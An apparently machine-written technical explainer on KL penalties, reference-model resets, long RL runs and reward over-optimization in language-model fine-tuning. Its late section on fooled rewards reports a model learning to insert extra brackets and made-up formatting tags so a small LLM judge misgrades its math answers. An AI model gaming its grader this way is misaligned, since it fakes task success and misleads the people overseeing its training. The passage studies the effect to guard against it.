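If the target is close to the current policy, the new policy will also be close to the current policy. This effect has been called a "KL leash". It keeps each new policy near the previous step's policy, which is the reference model only at the first step.

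Small steps can add up quickly because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If each step moves the policy by 0.001 nats and 100 steps point in the same direction, the total is roughly 10 nats, 100 times the sum of the individual divergences. The total would be only about 0.1 nats if the steps pointed in unrelated directions, even though the one-step bound is the same. In the unpenalized PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if the steps pointed in a consistent direction.

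When β is zero, Zhu and colleagues rely on clipping for the bound. With ε = 0.2, their general bound is 0.22 nats per token, or 22 nats for a 100-token response, in a single update. The bound is much tighter for small steps. They assume that clipping keeps every ratio inside its range, but a large step can push ratios outside it.

Their paper is mainly about the weights. In the RL-trained models they examined, 36 to 92 percent of the stored weights were identical to those of the starting model, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent after supervised training. Much of this comes from rounding, because the usual 16-bit format cannot store very small changes to a weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers, performance was the same but the weights no longer stayed unchanged. A count of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence about how far the policy has moved. Zhu and colleagues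 found similar patterns in models trained on human preferences with DPO and a related method, not PPO.

### Whether this closeness is incomplete optimization

When rewards are right-or-wrong and there is no KL penalty, a policy that is always correct already earns the maximum reward, however close it is to the reference model. Training it longer would not raise its reward, so its closeness is a property of the solution training reached.

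Large gains in accuracy also require surprisingly little movement. To raise average accuracy from p to a, a policy must move at least

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

nats from the reference model, averaged over prompts. The Qwen3-4B run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* went from 7 percent to about 50 percent accuracy on its training problems, which requires only 0.67 nats. A small KL divergence is therefore compatible with substantial learning, and one has to look at the reward to tell whether training is finished. That run still failed on half of its problems, so it may have been close and incomplete at the same time.

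If the objective includes a small KL penalty, a policy that concentrates on the most likely answers falls short of the optimum, but the shortfall can be tiny. "Always B" falls short of the tilted optimum by about 0.105β, or 0.01 when β is 0.1. By this measure, the policy is almost fully optimized, even though it no longer produces one of the two correct answers.

Available experiments on language models do not distinguish this kind of closeness from the effect of short training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that many runs have no explicit penalty, but that policies usually stay close to the starting model anyway because developers rarely train to convergence. They use this to justify analyzing such models as if a penalty were present. Longer training could distinguish the two explanations. If the policy is near a correct solution, its KL divergence should level off as accuracy approaches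 its maximum. If the run was merely short, KL divergence and accuracy should both keep rising.

### Graded rewards and learned reward models

The argument is much weaker for RLHF because graded scores rarely tie, so there is no large set of equally good policies of which training could reach the nearest. Without a KL penalty, the only optimal policy for a prompt is usually to always give the highest-scoring response. If the reference model gives that response a probability of e^−100 (an average of 1 nat per token over 100 tokens), the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 100 nats.

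The projection argument itself shows why right-or-wrong rewards are special. When rewards are positive or zero, the target at each round is the current policy multiplied by the reward and normalized. After t exact rounds, the policy is therefore

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · r(y)^t.

If every reward is 0 or 1, raising the rewards to a higher power doesn't change them, so the policy stops moving after one round. If A, B and C instead have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the policy keeps moving, because even a modest difference in reward compounds over the rounds. After one round, B has a probability of 0.82 and C has 0.18, and the policy is 2.33 nats from the reference model. After ten rounds, C has a probability of 0.99 and the policy is 4.54 nats away.

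Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, model one old and one new behavior and reach a compatible conclusion. Training on the policy's own samples preserves the old behavior when the target explicitly includes it. But one method they analyze, which favors high rewards, can shift all probability to the better-rewarded behavior if its KL penalty is too weak, and sampling from the policy then does not protect the old behavior.

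Errors in a learned reward model add to the problem, since the reward model may overrate the response that scores highest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this risk as the reason RLHF typically includes a KL penalty. Developers would have less need for the penalty if training on the policy's own samples reliably kept the policy near the reference model.

Sampling can still keep an RLHF policy close to the reference model, because PPO cannot directly reinforce a high-scoring response that never appears in a batch. But in that case the policy stays close because optimization is incomplete: a better policy exists, and training has not reached it.

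## What happens when training is pushed further

If incomplete optimization keeps a policy near the reference model, more optimization should move it farther away. Engineers can test this by training for longer, drawing more responses per prompt, weakening the KL penalty or changing the reference model. Whether the policy also becomes more useful depends largely on how reliable the reward is.

### Reference resets, step by step

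A reference reset replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy. Training then runs in stages:

1. Train with a KL penalty of weight β toward the reference model.
2. After a set number of steps, or when progress stops, make a copy of the policy the new reference model.
3. Continue with the same β, now penalizing distance from the copy.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns the KL penalty to zero, so the policy can move freely again. If every stage reaches its tilted optimum, the stages act like mirror-descent steps, and T stages with penalty weight β produce the same policy as a single run that reaches its optimum with weight β/T.

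The table shows three complete stages in the three-response example, with β = 0.5 throughout.

| Stages | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from that stage's reference | KL from the original reference | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.832 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.812 | 0.80 | 3.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 1.977 | 0.11 | 4.45 | 0.17 |

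Each stage moves the policy at most one nat from that stage's reference model, but together the stages move it 4.45 nats from the original one. On the original objective with β = 0.5, the final policy scores −0.25, while the untrained model scores 0.11. Resets therefore change the optimal policy as well as the path training takes toward it. A higher reward after a reset does not prove that the earlier policy fell short, because that policy may already have been optimal for the old β. Comparing the final policy with one from a single run that uses β/T from the start is more informative.

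### A guarantee for PPO with resets

Huang and colleagues, who proved that training can make good responses exponentially rare, also proved that resets can prevent this. With resets, the policy can get close to the maximum reward even when β is as large as the rewards. A β this large keeps each stage's target nearby and easy to reach, and the short moves accumulate over successive stages.

Their main theorem allows each stage to be slightly incomplete. Let C be the average number of responses one has to draw from the original reference model to see a best one. If every stage ends close enough to its own tilted optimum, the average reward after T stages is within

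β · log(2C) / T

of the maximum. On most prompts, the policy also never becomes less than half as likely as the original model to give a best response. For ten stages, "most" means at least 72 percent of prompts.

The theorem's requirement for "close enough" is very strict. The KL divergence from each stage's optimum may be at most 1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)), which is about 0.000008 nats for C = 6 and T = 10 stages. In the small experiments of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, PPO ended between 0.5 and 19 nats from its target. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so stages that end farther from their optima may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

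Huang and colleagues then show that a simplified PPO without clipping can meet this condition. In each stage, it draws one batch, takes many gradient steps on it, and penalizes distance from the policy that generated the batch, so the reference model and the sampling policy are the same. The number of gradient steps it needs grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed gap to the maximum reward, rather than exponentially as in their coverage-collapse example.

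This proof assumes that the network turns each prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and that training changes only the weights on those numbers. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the same numbers. Actual fine-tuning changes the features, and a reward model trained on human preferences is unlikely to be exactly linear in the policy's features, so the result describes a simplified version of RLHF.

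In this analysis, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to both its starting point and its target for the stage, so the gradient cannot become tiny while a much better policy is still nearby. Clipping limits how much a few responses with very large probability ratios can distort the estimate from a batch. This reduces the number of samples needed in the worst case but doesn't make the optimization easier.

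The clipping result also applies to more general policies, provided that they can represent each stage's target. But it bounds only the number of samples, and it assumes that some procedure nearly maximizes the clipped objective on each batch, which a few steps of PPO may not do. The clipping range must also be wide enough to contain the target. When β equals the largest reward, the theorem's range for the probability ratio of a whole response is 0.14 to 7.4. A stronger penalty allows tighter clipping because it brings the target closer.

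Huang and colleagues also analyze a version that draws fresh responses for every gradient step, and it still requires a strong penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the stage. This version is closer to practice, where engineers usually keep the same reference model for many batches.

Some production models are trained with a form of resets. For Kimi K1.5 and K2, Moonshot trained the policy to make its log ratios match the rewards, as in the straight-line test, but measured the ratios from a recent policy rather than the original one. The method subtracts the average reward where the exact formula has a normalizing term. Huang and colleagues show that this substitution adds a pull toward the recent policy, so even a perfectly optimized stage can miss its tilted optimum. A small part of the trained policy's closeness to the recent policy therefore comes from the loss function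 itself.

### Resets compared with a falling β

In an experiment on Reddit summaries, Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model beat every fixed β for Pythia 1B. They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference model and used a KL weight of β/i in stage i. The two methods have the same tilted optimum at the end of each stage.

The schedule did better than any fixed β but worse than the resets. Since the targets were nominally the same, the path of training seems to have affected the result.

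By step 1,200, the run with resets had completed six stages with β = 0.3, which corresponds to a single run with β = 0.05. A run without resets, with β = 0.06, had about the same proxy reward at that point, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The two policies had learned different ways to score well on the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to what happens late in each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, small random changes to the weights lower the reward less, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own responses. They reset every 200 gradient steps and found that longer stages generally gave better results, although stages of 400 steps required too much compute. On this account, training past the point where the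 reward stops rising is useful because the next stage then starts where the reward model is more reliable.

The experiment's code put the standard KL estimate from TRL, a popular training library, in the loss. This is GRPO's usual estimate, and it leads to a different target, for which the β/T rule does not hold. In the three-response example, two complete stages with β = 0.5 would give an average reward of 1.89, while one complete run with β = 0.25 would give 1.75. Some of the advantage of resets could therefore remain even with perfect convergence. The different target probably isn't the whole explanation, because the proxy rewards in the experiment were about equal.

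The benefit also did not carry over well to a second task. On AlpacaFarm's instructions, with β tuned separately for each method, resets won 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 percent of comparisons for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The win rates with an ordinary KL penalty were within a percentage point of these for the two smaller models and 3.6 points higher for the largest. The summarization result is good evidence that the path can matter, but it does not justify expecting resets to help in every RLHF run.

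### Very long runs

The best-known long runs come from NVIDIA's ProRL project. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model trained on math, programming, science, logic puzzle and instruction-following tasks whose answers could be checked by a program. The runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

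The long training raised average scores by 14.7 percent on math, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. The logic puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong format and lost credit even on simple arithmetic.

When the researchers extended the first run, its score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. They then reset the reference model, cleared the optimizer's stored statistics and resumed with the same settings, and the scores started rising again. They did further resets when progress stalled or scores dropped.

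This shows that the model could still learn more after the first run, but not that resetting the reference caused the further gains. Clearing the optimizer state could have stabilized training by itself. Later stages also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the maximum response length.

Liu and colleagues explain resets by saying that the KL term may come to dominate the loss. But with their β of 0.0001, a divergence of 1,000 nats would subtract only 0.1 from the reward, while a correct math answer earned 1. The penalty could still have dominated if its estimate spiked. They did see sudden jumps in KL divergence, and their estimate contains the ratio π_ref/π, which can become very large for a token that the policy now avoids.

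ProRL also eventually plateaued. *BroRL* (2025) continued training from a checkpoint at about 3,000 steps. With the original 16 responses per prompt, the average math score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then fell to 62.02. With 512 responses per prompt, it rose to 62.85 after 134 steps. Coding scores rose by 1.48 points with 512 responses and by 0.74 with 16.

These gains are small, and each step required 32 times as many responses per prompt. Still, they suggest that the plateau came partly from sampling. A correct answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 15 percent chance of appearing among 16 responses and a 99 percent chance among 512. A flat curve after thousands of steps can therefore mean that the sampled responses no longer provide enough signal to improve the policy, even though a better one exists.

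### Reward as a function of compute

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a general pattern in how performance grows with compute. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has since been updated. They fitted the share of correct answers on held-out problems with the curve

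R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is now the compute used, R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula separates changes that make training faster from changes that raise the ceiling.

If B is 1, a run that stops at C_mid achieves 50 percent of the possible gain. Doubling the compute raises this to 67 percent, a second doubling to 80 percent, and a third to 89 percent. A short run could therefore miss much of the possible gain even though its curve has begun to flatten.

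The ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. Cheng and colleagues found that performance typically plateaus only late in training, after most runs with limited compute have ended. Before then, a simpler curve in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount of performance fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Both curves explained over 99 percent of the variation on average, and in math both reliably predicted performance at up to twice the compute used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

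The two curves imply very different shortfalls. The simpler one has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a score that cannot exceed 100 percent. But if both curves fit the available data, we cannot tell from that data how much improvement remains.

On tasks with checkable answers, performance is usually still rising where shorter training recipes end, as it was for Olmo 3, though there are exceptions such as the Qwen3-4B run that leveled off early. The result of *BroRL* suggests that the fitted ceiling is specific to the training method, and it need not match the performance of the tilted optimum. These studies measure accuracy on checkable tasks, so they provide little evidence about how far from their optimum RLHF runs with learned rewards stop.

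### Keeping a run going with a penalty

One might expect a KL penalty to make training stop sooner. In some recent experiments, removing it had that effect instead.

*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 4 models to answer questions by writing database queries. For the smaller model, it compared β = 0 throughout with a schedule that set β to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without a penalty, the model's entropy (how varied its next-token choices are) collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. The model trained on the schedule kept improving past step 100 and ended 2.09 percentage points more accurate.

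GRPO needs responses to the same prompt to earn different rewards. In the larger, 31-billion-parameter model, typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 response groups in a step had any difference in reward. A penalty that preserves some variety in the responses can therefore allow more optimization in total, even though it resists each individual change to the model.

In the same study, more reinforcement learning raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.2 to 73.7 percent, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts barely changed, from 76.9 to 77.2 percent. Supervised training on worked solutions to hard questions raised that share to 81.3 percent.

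Liu and colleagues also found that training without a KL penalty led to an early loss of entropy. A small KL penalty, a higher upper clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the loss. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed it.

Gradually moving the reference model is another way to keep a penalty without holding the policy near its starting point. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference model. When the policy moves steadily in one direction, the average lags behind it, so the penalty slows the policy but does not stop it while the reward still favors further movement.

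A method that combines a moving reference with a more accurate KL estimate raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of hard math problems, from 50.8 percent with GRPO to 53.9 percent. It also raised the score of a model that answers questions with a search engine from 29.7 to 45.8 percent on one dataset. These results don't show how much each of the two changes contributed.

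Zhang and Ba also recommend a token-by-token penalty for reasoning tasks, so that a token is not penalized for divergence later in the response. They acknowledge that penalizing the whole response would match the stated objective more closely. A run that uses the token-by-token penalty could therefore converge completely without reaching the tilted optimum.

### Late decline when the reward is correct

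Training a model further can make it worse on new problems, even with a reward that checks answers perfectly. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with DAPO. The share of correct answers in training rose steadily, but accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose and then fell.

They went back to the checkpoint just before the decline and resumed training from there with different values of β. They also made that checkpoint the new reference model, which amounts to a reference reset. (Penalizing distance from the original model led to rapid deterioration.)

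| β | Accuracy on the examination |
|---|---|
| 0 | Declined immediately |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Improved briefly or held up for a while, then declined |
| 1.0 | Stable, with no further improvement |

Many recent runs use a KL penalty weight (β) of around 0.001, so this is evidence that standard penalties can fail to prevent late decline. None of the tested weights both prevented the decline and allowed further learning. The detailed test used only one model, one starting checkpoint and one small exam, so the result may not generalize.

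Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the KL divergence. A larger β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses, but had much less effect on KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's. This suggests that the policy was dropping some of the reference model's solutions. For example, if a reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training reduces the second probability to one in a million, KL(π‖π_ref) is only 0.11 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is 1.06.

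The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The main experiments used GRPO's KL estimate, whose per-token gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the direction that should keep the policy from dropping answers. A second estimate, with the correct gradient for KL(π‖π_ref), gave similar results. So neither a wrong gradient nor the direction of the penalty alone can be the main cause. One possible cause is that both penalties act only on text the policy still writes. If the policy stops starting solutions in a certain way, neither penalty trains it to finish them.

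Based on that idea, they added one correct response from the reference model to each group of training responses and adjusted the probability ratios to account for the mixture. This prevented the decline and allowed further gains.

Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder decline when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. The differences are small, but accuracy fell in all four harder groups.

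In such cases, the policy may be overfitting, getting closer to the optimum for its training problems while getting worse at others. A smaller shortfall on the training objective then brings no benefit, even though the reward contains no errors to exploit.

### When the reward can be fooled

Further training does much more harm when the reward contains errors. Ackermann and colleagues compared two kinds of correctness reward directly by training the same models with each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One reward was a fixed rule, and the other was a score from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which acted as a judge and was given the right answer. Both kinds of run also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

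| Reward for correctness | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty ended far below where it started. The smaller model's scores from the judge rose sharply, but its true accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to add extra brackets and made-up formatting tags that caused the judge to misgrade its answers.

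The gradient penalty in the last column steers the policy away from regions where small changes to its weights would change the reward a lot. It does not penalize distance from the reference model, yet it gave the best result in every row. Protecting a policy from reward errors therefore doesn't always require keeping it close to its starting point. But the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from single runs, and the judge was a small model that was probably easy to exploit.

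Reward models trained on human preferences have a similar problem, because they are less accurate on unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this during RLHF training. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that their model of the reward training data treated as impossible at that position. They then paired the policy's responses with responses from the initial model and checked whether the reward model and a gold reward model ranked each pair the same way.

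The reward model was correct on 75.9 percent of pairs with supported responses and 58.1 percent of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so longer training relied increasingly on scores that were only slightly better than chance.

These measurements help explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that gold reward eventually fell while proxy reward was still rising. They also explain why incomplete optimization can be useful in RLHF. A policy that stops early has a larger shortfall on the proxy objective, but it is more likely to keep producing outputs for which the reward model's scores are informative. When rewards are reliable and checkable, stopping at the same point may sacrifice improvement without this benefit.

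But a shortfall is crude protection, because it limits good changes along with bad ones. Dai and colleagues instead lower the estimated value of unsupported tokens and leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. In their idealized analysis, training then converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. That policy can be far from the reference model, as long as the reward model was trained on similar text.
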